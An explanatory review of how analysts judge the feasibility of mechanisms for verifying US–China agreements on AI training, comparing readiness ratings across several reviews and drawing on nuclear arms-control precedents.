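# How Analysts Compare the Feasibility of AI Verification Mechanisms

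## What is being compared, and what "feasible" means

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party to an agreement more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. This includes tools as different as satellite photographs and a circuit inside a chip. Nuclear arms control has had decades to refine its verification methods, but those for AI are new and mostly untried. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, identifies more than twenty mechanisms, many of which nobody has yet built or stress-tested.

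Interest in identifying promising verification mechanisms grew in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research themselves. Amodo argued in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that verification technology would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. In August, IFP, an American think tank, responded by recommending funding for a consortium of government and industry to build prototypes, shared hardware for testing them, prize competitions, a fully verifiable data centre, and research programmes at two federal agencies. By IFP's optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. A field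 this small cannot pursue twenty ideas at once, so funders have to choose among them.

Diplomacy on AI has meanwhile advanced faster than the means of verifying agreements. According to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, the US and China formalised an AI dialogue in September 2026, and the US wanted a hotline for incidents. In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

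### A case to reason with

Suppose the United States and China go further and promise to declare to each other every training run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A training run is the long computation that turns data into a working AI model. The threshold is only an illustration. If one AI chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours, or some 32,000 chips running continuously for three months. A run that large needs buildings, electricity and staff, so a foreign government has some chance of noticing it.

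Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Much smaller thresholds would affect ordinary consumers. A hundred high-end gaming cards have roughly the computing power of 33 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, so a rule that applied to tens of AI chips would require someone to track gaming computers.

Analysts also borrow their names for the two parties from computer security. The Prover must show that it complies, and the Verifier checks. In the running case, each country plays both roles. China is the Prover when the United States checks its data centres, and the Verifier when it checks American ones. A private company can also be a Prover, and an international agency can act as Verifier. The process begins when the Prover declares what computing hardware it owns and what it ran on it. The United Nations' *Verification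 of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside oversight. Enforcement, which covers what happens after a Verifier finds a violation, is a separate problem.

### The families of mechanism

On-chip mechanisms are functions built into the AI chip. For example, a chip could sign a cryptographic certificate recording which code and data produced a model, and the Verifier could compare the certificates with the declared training runs. This family of mechanisms gives the most direct view of the computation, but the Verifier has to trust a chip that sits in the Prover's building and that the Prover's industry may have designed.

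Off-chip mechanisms use a separate device to observe an unmodified chip. The simplest example is a power sensor on a rack of servers. If the rack draws more electricity than its declared work should need, it may be doing undeclared work.

Personnel-based mechanisms rely on the difficulty of keeping many people quiet. An engineer who knew of an undeclared run could report it to the Verifier through a protected whistleblower programme. The pool of possible informants has been large. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. They also warned that automation could shrink the pool. That could weaken these mechanisms for automated AI research, which the signatories of the July letter want governments to be able to pace.

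In an inspection, the Verifier sends people to the site. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work alongside data centre employees, examine the hardware and question staff about their work. National technical means, a term from arms control, are monitoring methods a state can use without the other side's permission. Satellites are the standard example. An infrared image might show an unexplained source of heat where the Prover has declared no data centre.

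Other writers group the methods differently. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods into national technical means, methods that depend on access and methods that depend on hardware. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. RAND's researchers put intelligence work in the personnel-based family, even though it may include intercepted signals and hacking. The choice of grouping matters little, because methods in the same family do different jobs, which makes a family the wrong thing to rank.

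### Four things a Verifier has to establish

The jobs come from nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks what states declare about their nuclear material, verifies that declarations are "correct" (they describe what is really there) and "complete" (they leave nothing out). Baker and colleagues started with this pair and added a check on the content of what the Prover declares, because a Prover can truthfully declare something that breaks the rules and hope that nobody examines it closely. They also divided completeness in two, because a Prover can cheat by misusing a data centre that the Verifier knows about or by building a secret one.

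| Subgoal | How a Prover might cheat | Mechanisms that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared models and outputs were produced as claimed | Declare a training run at half its true size | Certificates signed by the chip; re-running random segments of the training on trusted chips; network taps that log data passing between chips |
| Declared models, data and code have the required properties | Declare a model honestly although it lacks a required safety approval | Tests run confidentially on the Prover's own chips; tests on separate, trusted chips |
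| The use of known data centres is accounted for | Train a secret model in a data centre declared as serving customers | Power sensors; network taps; certificates signed by the chip |
| No large data centres are hidden | Assemble undeclared chips in a building that looks like something else | Tracing chips from factory to destruction; chips that refuse to work without a licence; satellite images followed by inspections |

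Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work can contribute to every row. The subgoal about known data centres is central to what the field calls compute accounting, in which the Verifier checks that declared and permitted activities explain all large-scale use of AI chips. Baker and colleagues chose to account for chips, rather than electricity or algorithms, because chips are specialised and bulky. Electricity has too many other uses, and an algorithm fits on a pocket-sized device.

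The argument that connects the subgoals to compliance is deductive. If every declared large use complies, and there are no undeclared large uses, then every large use complies. RAND's researchers acknowledge one gap. A Prover could do part of a forbidden run in a known data centre and the rest in a hidden one, keeping each part below the threshold. They suggest adding a margin, so that in the running example the Verifier would look for undeclared activity from 5 × 10²⁵ operations upwards.

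It follows that mechanisms compete only within a subgoal. Write p₁ to p₄ for the probability that the Verifier catches a violation of each of the four kinds. A Prover who wants above all to escape detection will choose the kind with the lowest probability, so the chance that the whole regime catches it is roughly

P(detection) = min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄).

Suppose, as an invented example, that power sensors catch 90% of secret runs in known data centres, satellites find 30% of hidden data centres, and the remaining two subgoals are secure. The Prover will then build a hidden data centre, and the regime as a whole will catch it 30% of the time, even though the sensors would rank far above the satellites in a single list. Improving the sensors to 99% would not change that figure, while dropping the satellites because of their low score would reduce it to zero. The formula is a heuristic, since a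 hidden data centre costs much more than misusing an existing one, and a Prover short of money or time might accept a greater risk of discovery to avoid the expense.

Some apparent disagreements in the literature come from overlooking that a mechanism's feasibility depends on the subgoal it serves. Scher and Thiergart give inspections an important role and expect them to substitute for a good deal of missing technology, while Baker and colleagues, in their RAND report, list inspections as merely supplementary. These assessments can both be right, because Scher and Thiergart mean inspections of data centres whose location the Verifier already knows, and Baker and colleagues mean searches for data centres that a Prover has concealed, perhaps underground or under water. A whistleblower programme also needs a separate rating for each subgoal, since different people would know about a falsified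 training record than about a secret building.

The rule matters too, because narrower rules need fewer subgoals. A cap on how much computing power each country may own requires only a declaration of ownership and a search for hidden data centres; how the owners use the chips is irrelevant. A rule that a company must run the model it claims to run requires only a check that outputs were produced as claimed. The running case lies in between. It requires no safety test, so the subgoal about properties is barely needed, and the Verifier can largely ignore computing other than training, provided it can tell the two apart.

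This last condition affects the assessment of workload classification, which uses coarse measurements such as power draw to distinguish training a model from using a finished one. Baker and colleagues judge it too coarse to complete any of their subgoals for the broad range of rules they consider. But it could provide much of the verification needed for a rule requiring developers to declare training runs. It might not do so for long, since developers increasingly use finished models to generate data for training new ones, which blurs the distinction the method depends on.

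### Three kinds of feasibility

People who call a mechanism feasible may mean several things. A mechanism is technically feasible if it would detect violations even when a capable opponent tried to defeat it. It is operationally feasible if people could manufacture, install and staff it across the AI industry in the time available. It is politically feasible if both governments would accept it on their own territory as well as the other side's.

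Off-chip sensors face different technical, operational and political obstacles. Technically, the Verifier must infer what a chip is doing from measurements such as power draw, and parts of that inference have no complete solution yet. Operationally, small margins of error might require a sensor for every AI chip in every data centre, which means making and fitting millions of them; one sensor per rack would be far cheaper but less precise. Politically, a foreign government's device inside an AI data centre is an obvious means of espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that the parties jointly vet a common design and physically scan the finished devices, which may reassure the Prover but adds to the operational burden.

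One kind of feasibility can partly make up for another. Scher and Thiergart concede that many of the ideal technical solutions do not exist yet, but argue that greater access can often replace them if political will is strong. IFP largely agrees on the facts. It thinks governments would probably have to resort to large-scale inspections or shut down data centres to make a reliable international agreement today, and concludes that they should develop better technology so that they can agree on something narrower than a shutdown. AI Frontiers holds that simple inspection methods could already make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. In practice, the dispute is mostly about how much intrusion governments will accept, which engineering tests cannot settle.

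Analysts also can't treat political will as fixed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) observes that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether the states involved can verify it. If so, a working prototype may persuade a government that would have rejected the same idea as a proposal, and it would be a mistake to rule out a mechanism early merely because nobody would accept it today.

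### Six properties to judge by

Baker and colleagues assess individual mechanisms on six properties. They chose these six because history and states' incentives suggest that these properties will determine whether a verification regime is acceptable.

Detection probability is the chance of catching a violation quickly when a highly motivated major government commits it. Speed matters because the forbidden run in the running example lasts three months, and an annual check could come long after the model was finished. Parties can usually speed up detection by checking more often, but the cost rises roughly in proportion, so quarterly checks cost about four times as much as annual ones.

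The false alarm rate is how often innocent activity sets off the mechanism. If a Verifier checks 100 data centres every month and 1% of the checks on honest operators raise an alarm, it will have about twelve false alarms a year. If there is also one real violation that year and the Verifier catches it, only one alarm in thirteen is genuine. Each false alarm means an accusation, or at least an awkward question, between two governments that do not trust each other.

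Confidentiality and security both concern the Prover's safety and are easily confused. Confidentiality is about what the Verifier learns. A compliance test that returns only "yes" or "no" reveals almost nothing, while one that returns a large file could expose the Prover's algorithms. Security is about what the Verifier could do to the Prover's systems. A chip that needs regular licences from the Verifier may reveal no secrets but still let a rival switch off a country's data centres. The Prover can reduce this risk by issuing the licences itself while the Verifier watches, so that the Verifier can see what is running but cannot block it.

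Setup speed is how long research, development and installation would take. Whistleblower programmes do well on it because they need no new technology. On-chip mechanisms may do very badly, since secure versions could require replacing chips already in use. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

That sum also belongs under cost, the last of the six, which covers computation as well as money. Zero-knowledge proofs, for example, could help with the confidentiality problem because these cryptographic methods let a Prover demonstrate a fact about a computation without revealing its secret inputs. But Baker and colleagues estimated from results available in early 2025 that using them to verify a language model's output took roughly 500,000 times as much computing as running the model. The methods they reviewed also did not keep the model's architecture secret.

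Detection probability and false alarms mainly affect technical feasibility, while setup speed and cost mainly affect operational feasibility. Confidentiality and security mainly affect what governments will accept. A readiness rating, which expresses how close a mechanism is to use, combines several of these factors into one figure, so it can easily hide which one is the obstacle.

### What a feasibility claim has to specify

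Nobody can check the claim that network taps are feasible without knowing which rule the taps would verify and which adversary they would face. A mechanism that suffices for one rule may be useless for another. Adversaries also differ in what they can do. Baker and colleagues assume a government that can enlist its chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users in a joint deception, and many of the computer security experts they interviewed said this differs from the threats they usually consider. A mechanism that would stop a single dishonest company might quickly fail against such a government.

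The claim also needs to specify a deadline, because the ranking of mechanisms depends on how much time there is to prepare. If an agreement had to begin next month, the Verifier would have to choose among interviews, whistleblowers, inspections and intelligence. If there were ten years to prepare, secure chips might be better than all of these. The claim should also state how much political will it assumes, because that determines whether inspectors may enter a building, whether the Prover will hand over chip designs, and how much money is available.

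*Verification for International AI Governance* comes closer than most to meeting this standard. It concludes, on deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, that states could probably verify the regulation of AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That conclusion includes a rough rule, a deadline, a degree of effort and some idea of the opposition, though people could easily disagree about what counts as "serious". For the running case, a claim precise enough to be wrong might be that within eighteen months, if both governments admit inspectors to declared sites, power sensors on every server rack would give the United States at least an 80% chance of detecting an undeclared training run of 10²⁶ operations before it finished, in a known Chinese data centre whose operator was helping the state hide it.

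## Literature reviews and readiness ratings

The easiest way to compare twenty mechanisms is to read what engineers and policy researchers have written about them and grade each one. Several reviewers have done this since 2024. Their grades are partly judgment calls, because they depend on where the reviewers searched, which proposals they treated as one mechanism, what they meant by each grade, and which sources they believed when sources disagreed. Two reviewers can therefore read the same papers and agree on the facts but still rank the mechanisms differently.

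### The first reviews, in 2024

Akash Wasil and three co-authors published *Verification methods for international AI agreements* in August 2024. They read the literature on AI governance and on verification in fields such as nuclear security, talked informally to specialists, and looked for methods that could expose unauthorised training runs or data centres. They found ten: five national technical means (remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence), three kinds of inspection (of data centres, chip factories and AI developers) and two methods that depend on how manufacturers build chips (location tracking and automatic reporting by the chip). A negotiator can see from this grouping whose cooperation each method needs, but not how well any of them would work.

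Wasil and colleagues also estimated how much more research each method needed and gave a one-line reason for each estimate. Governments have used whistleblowers and financial intelligence before. Inspectors have the expertise to visit a data centre but would need to know what standards to check. Energy monitoring exists, but few people have studied what it reveals about training. Both hardware methods need further development. Most of these reasons rely on precedent, which is easy to check but can mislead. Satellite imaging has decades of precedent, yet the researchers point out that a state could bury a data centre and pump its heat into a large body of water.

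Even the number ten depends on how the methods are divided. The same paper contains a table of twelve, which lists national intelligence services separately and splits automatic reporting into two designs, one that limits which chips can be connected and one that relies on the chip's firmware. Neither count is wrong, but any claim about how many mechanisms are ready will change when someone splits or merges a row. The researchers also said that their search was not systematic, so a method's absence from the ten, as with network taps, is not evidence against it.

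Scher and Thiergart published their review three months later. They started from three things an agreement might need to verify: where AI chips are, that known chips are not doing a large training run, and that the results of model evaluations are authentic. They divided the possible methods much more finely. Their table for locating chips alone has 37 rows, including separate ones for tracking chips by timing signals, phone masts and GPS. Most rows have a feasibility grade and an estimate of how long it would take to design and deploy the measure.

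A grade of High means they knew of no major technological hurdle, or in their words, that "the world basically knows how to do this". Medium means the measure needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. Low means the measure is either a very difficult technological project or particularly hard politically.

Scher and Thiergart graded each measure on the assumption that governments badly want it to work, as if the whole world were responding the way the United States did to the attacks of 11 September 2001. On that assumption, finding thousands of people to install equipment is easy, and most of the estimated time goes on research and development. They called these assumptions very optimistic and said they had made the estimates quickly and had low confidence in most of them. Their rating of "High, under a year" for counting chips in data centres therefore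 applies to an emergency. If the United States and China reached the agreement in the running example through ordinary diplomacy, settling who the inspectors should be could take the first year.

A grade of Low is harder to interpret than its definition suggests. Scher and Thiergart gave this grade to checking the numerical precision of a chip's calculations, one proposed way to recognise AI work, although they thought it would take less than a year to implement. The obstacle is that precision does not reliably distinguish training a model from using one, rather than any political or engineering difficulty. Yet they graded satellite photography High while noting that it is unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. A funder who sorted their table by grade would put satellite photography near the top because it is easy and precision checks near the bottom because they are uninformative,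 although both methods have the same weakness.

Their grades are more useful for showing how much access improves verification. They gave a Medium to distinguishing training from other work by power draw alone, and thought a state could disguise the closely related pattern of chip utilisation if it accepted a cost increase of perhaps 20%. They gave a High, with under two years to implement, to a version in which inspectors briefly see the code. The inspectors record the power draw and network traffic of approved work while they can confirm what is running. Later they monitor only these measurements, and ask to see the code again if the pattern changes. The sensors are much the same in both versions, so most of the improvement comes from the Prover letting inspectors see the code.

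In March 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published MIRI's *Summary* to explain its researchers' 2024 report to a wider audience. The *Summary* repeated the earlier estimates that inspections could start almost immediately and that current chips were not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker. It contains no revised grades, so someone who cites it as a 2026 assessment is mostly citing judgements from 2024.

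### A scale borrowed from engineering

Samar Ansari, of the University of Chester, tried to make the comparison more systematic in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026). Ansari surveyed the governance literature from 2022 to 2026 and engineering work on secure chips and supply chains, collected every hardware-level proposal, and merged those that overlapped, which left twenty mechanisms. Ansari then graded them on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels (TRLs), NASA's nine-step scale that runs from the observation of a basic principle (1) to a system proven in use (9).

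Five months later, in *Beyond Training* (2026), Ansari applied the method to mechanisms that govern inference, the use of finished models. This time Ansari required each mechanism to have at least two sources, dropped two candidates that did not, and checked the remaining twenty against the product documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Ansari describes the rating scale as identical to the April one, but the definitions differ.

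| Rating | April 2026: hardware | September 2026: inference |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Functional prototypes or production systems exist (TRL 7–9) | A major provider has the underlying commercial technology in production |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research (TRL 4–6) | The underlying technology exists; integration or scaling up would take roughly 2 to 3 years |
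| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without working prototypes (TRL 2–3) | Foundational research exists but key components are missing; roughly 5 to 10 years |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to implementation (TRL 1) | An academic concept with no production-stage implementation |

The important change is to the definition of "deployable" in the top row. In April, a mechanism counted as deployable if there was a working prototype or system. In September, it was enough for a large company to have the underlying technology in production, even if no one had adapted it for governing AI. Ansari graded capability-evaluation reporting as deployable on this basis because developers already publish the results of tests on their own models, although a foreign Verifier would have to trust the developer's reports.

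Ansari is open about this and assesses assurance separately, concluding that no mechanism is adequate against a highly capable state that operates the model itself. But the change makes the totals hard to compare. In the September paper, fifteen of the twenty inference mechanisms are rated currently deployable, while in the April table only eight of the twenty hardware mechanisms reach that tier, some only in their simplest form. Part of that gap exists because the world is readier to govern the use of models than the hardware, but part comes from the new definition.

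The September definition is also difficult to apply consistently. Some models send each request through a few specialised parts of the network, and a provider could log which parts were active. No provider studied offers customers these logs, but the data exist internally, so Ansari grades the mechanism near-term. Providers also have power readings from their data-centre meters and chips, but do not break them down by request. Ansari grades monitoring based on these readings speculative, which elsewhere in the paper means that no underlying technology exists. By the reasoning applied to the logs, it should also be near-term.

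### What to do when sources disagree

In April, Ansari used the more conservative assessment wherever sources disagreed about readiness. This rule guards against overly optimistic ratings, since inventors in this literature often assess their own proposals. It also makes it harder for a reviewer to choose whichever source suits the argument.

But a rule that takes the most cautious of many opinions will tend to give grades that are too low. Suppose each source has a one in five chance of underrating a mechanism. With one source, the rule produces too low a grade 20% of the time. With five independent sources, the chance that at least one underrates it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A mechanism that many people have studied can therefore get a worse grade than an equally good one that only its inventor has described.

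The rule also assumes that the reviewer can tell what grade a source would have given, but most sources don't use the scale. Ansari reports that Sastry and colleagues, in a 2024 paper on computing power and AI governance, called hardware-based remote enforcement "highly speculative" and "unproven". Taken literally, "highly speculative" would put it in the lowest tier. Ansari grades a closely related idea, remote attestation, as requiring R&D, or as near-term if it builds on commercial security features. In remote attestation, a chip proves its status to a distant regulator and can lose performance if its licence expires. Ansari's grade may well be right, since "speculative" in ordinary prose need not mean TRL 1, but it depended on a judgement that the rule could not make. Ansari lists as a limitation of the April paper that the ratings are one author's reading of the literature, not the result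 of formal expert elicitation or an independent readiness review.

In September Ansari extended the rule so that a rating should assume an adversary wherever the academic literature does not cover how a mechanism would perform against one. This is sensible for governance, but it fits poorly with the new definition of deployable. If a rating means only that a company has a product in service, it cannot be lowered because someone might defeat the product. Ansari answers that a rating holds only against the kind of adversary the product was built to resist. That makes each rating defensible, but it undermines the total of fifteen, which adds together claims about different adversaries.

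### The finding about treaties

The main result of the April paper is that the hardware mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari's leading examples, all of which require R&D, are on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, and built-in switches that can disable the hardware. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues, in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

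This is a serious problem for anyone planning an agreement around such chips, but less serious for verification in general, because the review covered hardware and left out whistleblowers and interviews. Of the six mechanisms that Ansari puts at the core of a treaty regime, physical inspection is already deployable and control of the chip supply chain is at least near-term. The pattern holds for technology that would let a Verifier check compliance without entering the building.

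The result is also partly circular, because part of the difference in maturity between the mechanisms treaties need and the rest comes from holding the former to a harder test. Ansari grades secure chip features by whether they would withstand a nation state, because a treaty demands it, and by that standard they need research. Ansari rates workload classification "currently deployable" for cooperative settings, based on a classifier that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures when nobody was trying to fool it. Ansari also rates power monitoring as deployable for coarse detection, while noting that no published study has measured its false alarm rate.

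### Seven mechanisms and a second opinion

*Beyond Training* is unusual in this literature for checking whether a second rater would give the same grades. The second rater independently graded seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two, for which the second rater gave the more cautious grade. Ansari reports a quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.74 and an unweighted kappa of 0.53.

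Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If pₒ is the observed share of agreements and pₑ is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Calculating pₑ requires knowing how often each rater used each grade. The two disputed mechanisms are both deployable in Ansari's final table, and given that, only one set of ratings reproduces both published kappas:

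| | Second rater: deployable | Second rater: near-term | Second rater: requires R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari: deployable | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Ansari: near-term | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ansari: requires R&D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ansari used the three grades five times, once and once. The second rater used them three times, three times and once. If they had distributed those grades without looking at the mechanisms, the expected share of agreements would be

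pₑ = (5 × 3 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 1) / 49 = 19/49 ≈ 0.39.

The observed share is 5/7, or about 0.71, so κ = (0.71 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) ≈ 0.53.

The weighted version counts a disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-step difference counts four times as much as a one-step one. The two disagreements add up to 2, and chance would have produced about 7.7, which gives 1 − 2/7.7 ≈ 0.74. The weighting is reasonable because the grades have a natural order, and Ansari chose it before the rating began. By a common convention, 0.74 is "substantial" agreement and 0.53 is "moderate".

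With seven items, neither label means much. If the second rater had given a near-term grade to one more of the mechanisms that Ansari called deployable, the unweighted kappa would have fallen to 0.38. With one fewer disagreement, it would have risen to 0.73. The weighted figure depends heavily on the single mechanism that both raters thought required R&D. This was either zero-knowledge proofs or a hardware certificate for each output, the only two mechanisms with that grade, and few people would call either ready. Without that mechanism, both kappas would be 0.33. A 95% confidence interval for the rate of exact agreement runs from 29% to 96%. If the second rater had distributed the same seven grades among the mechanisms at random, five matches would have occurred one time in fourteen.

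Both disagreements were about whether a mechanism was near-term or deployable, which suggests that the scale is weak at the boundary that determines the headline figure of fifteen. One concerned cryptographic signatures on the actions an AI agent takes. Providers can authenticate these records themselves, but no deployed version lets an outsider verify where they came from. The other concerned reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, which is possible today but only useful if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. In each case, a careful rater could say that the mechanism exists or that only part of it does. The final table keeps Ansari's more optimistic grade for both. If the conservative rule had applied to raters as well as sources, the total would have been thirteen.

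A larger sample would show how reproducible the grades are but not whether they are correct, because two people working from the same definitions and product documentation can make the same mistake.

### The same mechanisms in different reviews

The reviews overlap enough to compare, but two of the mechanisms below need explaining first. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) device is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and can monitor or restrict what the chip does. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that hides code and data even from the machine's owner and can certify which program ran there.

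| Mechanism | Wasil and colleagues, August 2024 | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Ansari, April 2026 | Ansari, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of data centres | Expertise exists, standards needed | High, under 1 year (counting chips) | Currently deployable | Not rated |
| Chip location tracking | Further research needed | High, 2–4 years (timing signals) | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware | Not rated |
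| On-chip metering | Further research needed (chip-based reporting) | Medium, 1–3 years (firmware licences that can cap operations) | Requires R&D | Not rated |
| FlexHEG devices | Not rated | Medium, 2–5 years | Requires R&D | Not rated |
| Trusted execution environments | Not rated | Medium, 1–4 years | Requires R&D (governance-grade use on AI chips) | Near-term (inference) |

Most of the apparent disagreement about location tracking comes from the rating scales. In this method, a server sends a chip a message that only the holder of the chip's secret key can answer, and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Scher and Thiergart rated this High because they saw no major technological hurdle. Ansari called the software version near-term because it needs engineering but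 no fundamental research. These are nearly the same judgement, and Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) was a source for both. Ansari reports that Brass and Aarne thought a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

The remaining difference is in how the ratings treat attackers. If the Prover can extract the chip's key, another device can answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart mentioned this in a note and left the grade at High, while Ansari graded tamper-resistant hardware separately and gave it a lower grade. A funder concerned about a state adversary should use the lower grade.

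*Beyond Training* describes a mechanism that tracks which region or data centre served a request, and grades it as deployable. This mechanism records where the provider routed the request, but does not establish where the chip is. Someone merging the two taxonomies by title could easily count the grade as evidence that chip location tracking is ready.

The two ratings for on-chip metering are compatible because they describe different mechanisms. Scher and Thiergart's Medium applies to the nearest entry in their table, an operating licence that limits the number of operations and that a firmware update could add to existing chips. They thought it very unlikely to be secure against a state by itself, though cameras and tamper-evident seals might make it effective. Ansari's "requires R&D" applies to a stronger mechanism, dedicated circuits that keep count even when the owner attacks them. In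 one such design, by James Petrie, a chip would contain 10,000 small security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, for a total of at most 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari suspects that this will not be enough once designers add protection against attackers who disturb the chip's voltage or read secrets from its power use.

Scher and Thiergart and Ansari both rated FlexHEG devices, and both relied mainly on a 2024 interim report by Petrie, Aarne and two colleagues, who were confident that some variant was technically feasible but expected early versions to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart rated the devices Medium because they were judging how much effort the project would take if governments wanted it urgently. Ansari rated them "requires R&D" because that scale measures what exists, and there was no working prototype. In November 2024,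 Scher and Thiergart thought that one version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years. Seventeen months later, Ansari reported that nobody had fabricated the design or tested it against physical attack. The estimate assumed a global emergency effort that never happened, so the lack of progress doesn't refute it, but it does show that such an estimate predicts little without that effort.

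Trusted execution environments are the most puzzling row, since the same author raised their grade by one in five months. Most of the change comes from a difference in the task being rated. In April, Ansari assessed whether they could certify a frontier training run across hundreds or thousands of chips, but the implementations Ansari reviewed supported only one. In September, Ansari assessed whether a provider could certify which model produced a single answer. Infrastructure companies already sell the technology for that, so AI providers only need to decide to offer it. The September definition also favours a higher grade because it emphasises commercial products. Newer hardware may also explain part of the change. The April paper took the one-chip limit from Petrie's 2024 report, which expected Nvidia to lift it in the next generation of chips, and by September Ansari was citing security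 features on the newer B200. The April grade is the relevant one for the running example, which concerns training, although someone should check whether the one-chip limit still holds.

The reviews come closest to agreement on inspection, probably because inspectors can clearly count chips, which leaves the least to interpret.

### Four reviews, one small literature

The columns of the table broadly agree once these differences are removed, but the reviews share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent reviews would provide. Scher and Thiergart list the earlier work behind their grades for location tracking, firmware licences, FlexHEG devices and trusted execution environments, and Aarne is an author of at least one source for each. Ansari relies on the same three publications by Aarne and colleagues. If those publications overestimated how well a chip can protect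 a key, every review would repeat the error.

The reviewers also read and advised each other. Scher and Thiergart thank Petrie, two of Wasil's co-authors, and Mauricio Baker, who led the RAND report. Wasil and colleagues credit Baker with some of their suggestions. Ansari's rating of physical inspection as deployable rests partly on Wasil and colleagues' earlier judgment that it needed no breakthrough. Such contact is to be expected in so small a field, and the advice probably made the reviews better. But it also means that reviewers can repeat each other's errors, which can then look like a consensus.

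A standard formula from statistics gives a sense of how much the overlap matters. If n estimates are equally reliable and each pair has errors with correlation ρ, their average is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. Nobody has measured ρ for these reviews. If it were 0.8, four reviews would be worth 4 / 3.4, or about 1.2. Even at 0.5 they would be worth only 1.6.

Agreement between reviewers still has some value, since compatible conclusions about Petrie's report from Scher and Thiergart and from Ansari are evidence that they read it correctly. But to learn whether a device would work, a funder has to trace each rating to what somebody built, measured or calculated. The evidence for location tracking is a feasibility study with a cost estimate, and for Petrie's metering design it is a circuit that exists only on paper. FlexHEG devices are supported by a design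 report from people who want to build them. Trusted execution environments are commercial products, but their makers did not design them to resist a government that physically holds the chip. A published laboratory attempt to extract the key from one of those chips would add more to the comparison than a fifth review of the same papers.

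## Evidence from past verification regimes

Laboratory tests can show whether an attacker can extract a chip's secret key, but not whether Beijing would let American inspectors near the chip. Technical reviews mostly leave this political question open. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, treats verification as a question of technical feasibility, but says legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop an agreement before technical limits do. It doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. For evidence of what rival governments will accept, analysts look to agreements rivals have already negotiated, most of them about nuclear weapons.

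An analyst using this method chooses some past agreements, works out what made their verification acceptable to the parties or effective against cheating, and asks whether the same conditions hold for AI. Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND report, applied it most thoroughly in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which examined treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American and Soviet (later Russian) limits on missiles and bombers, and bans on nuclear tests. Baker called a difficulty manageable if states had adopted a nuclear verification system that faced one at least as great, and the system had worked. A single precedent is enough to meet this standard, so the conclusions depend heavily on which cases the analyst studies and how closely.

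### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev proposed three a year and the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only category that required intrusive verification.

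Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, stresses that neither number of inspections, three or seven, came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Suppose, for illustration, that seismologists could not explain 70 tremors a year and one of them was a secret test. Inspectors choosing sites at random would have a 4% chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 10% chance with seven. Neither chance is reassuring by itself, so the value of an inspection presumably depended on how well inspectors could use other evidence to choose sites, and on how much a cheat feared even a small chance of exposure.

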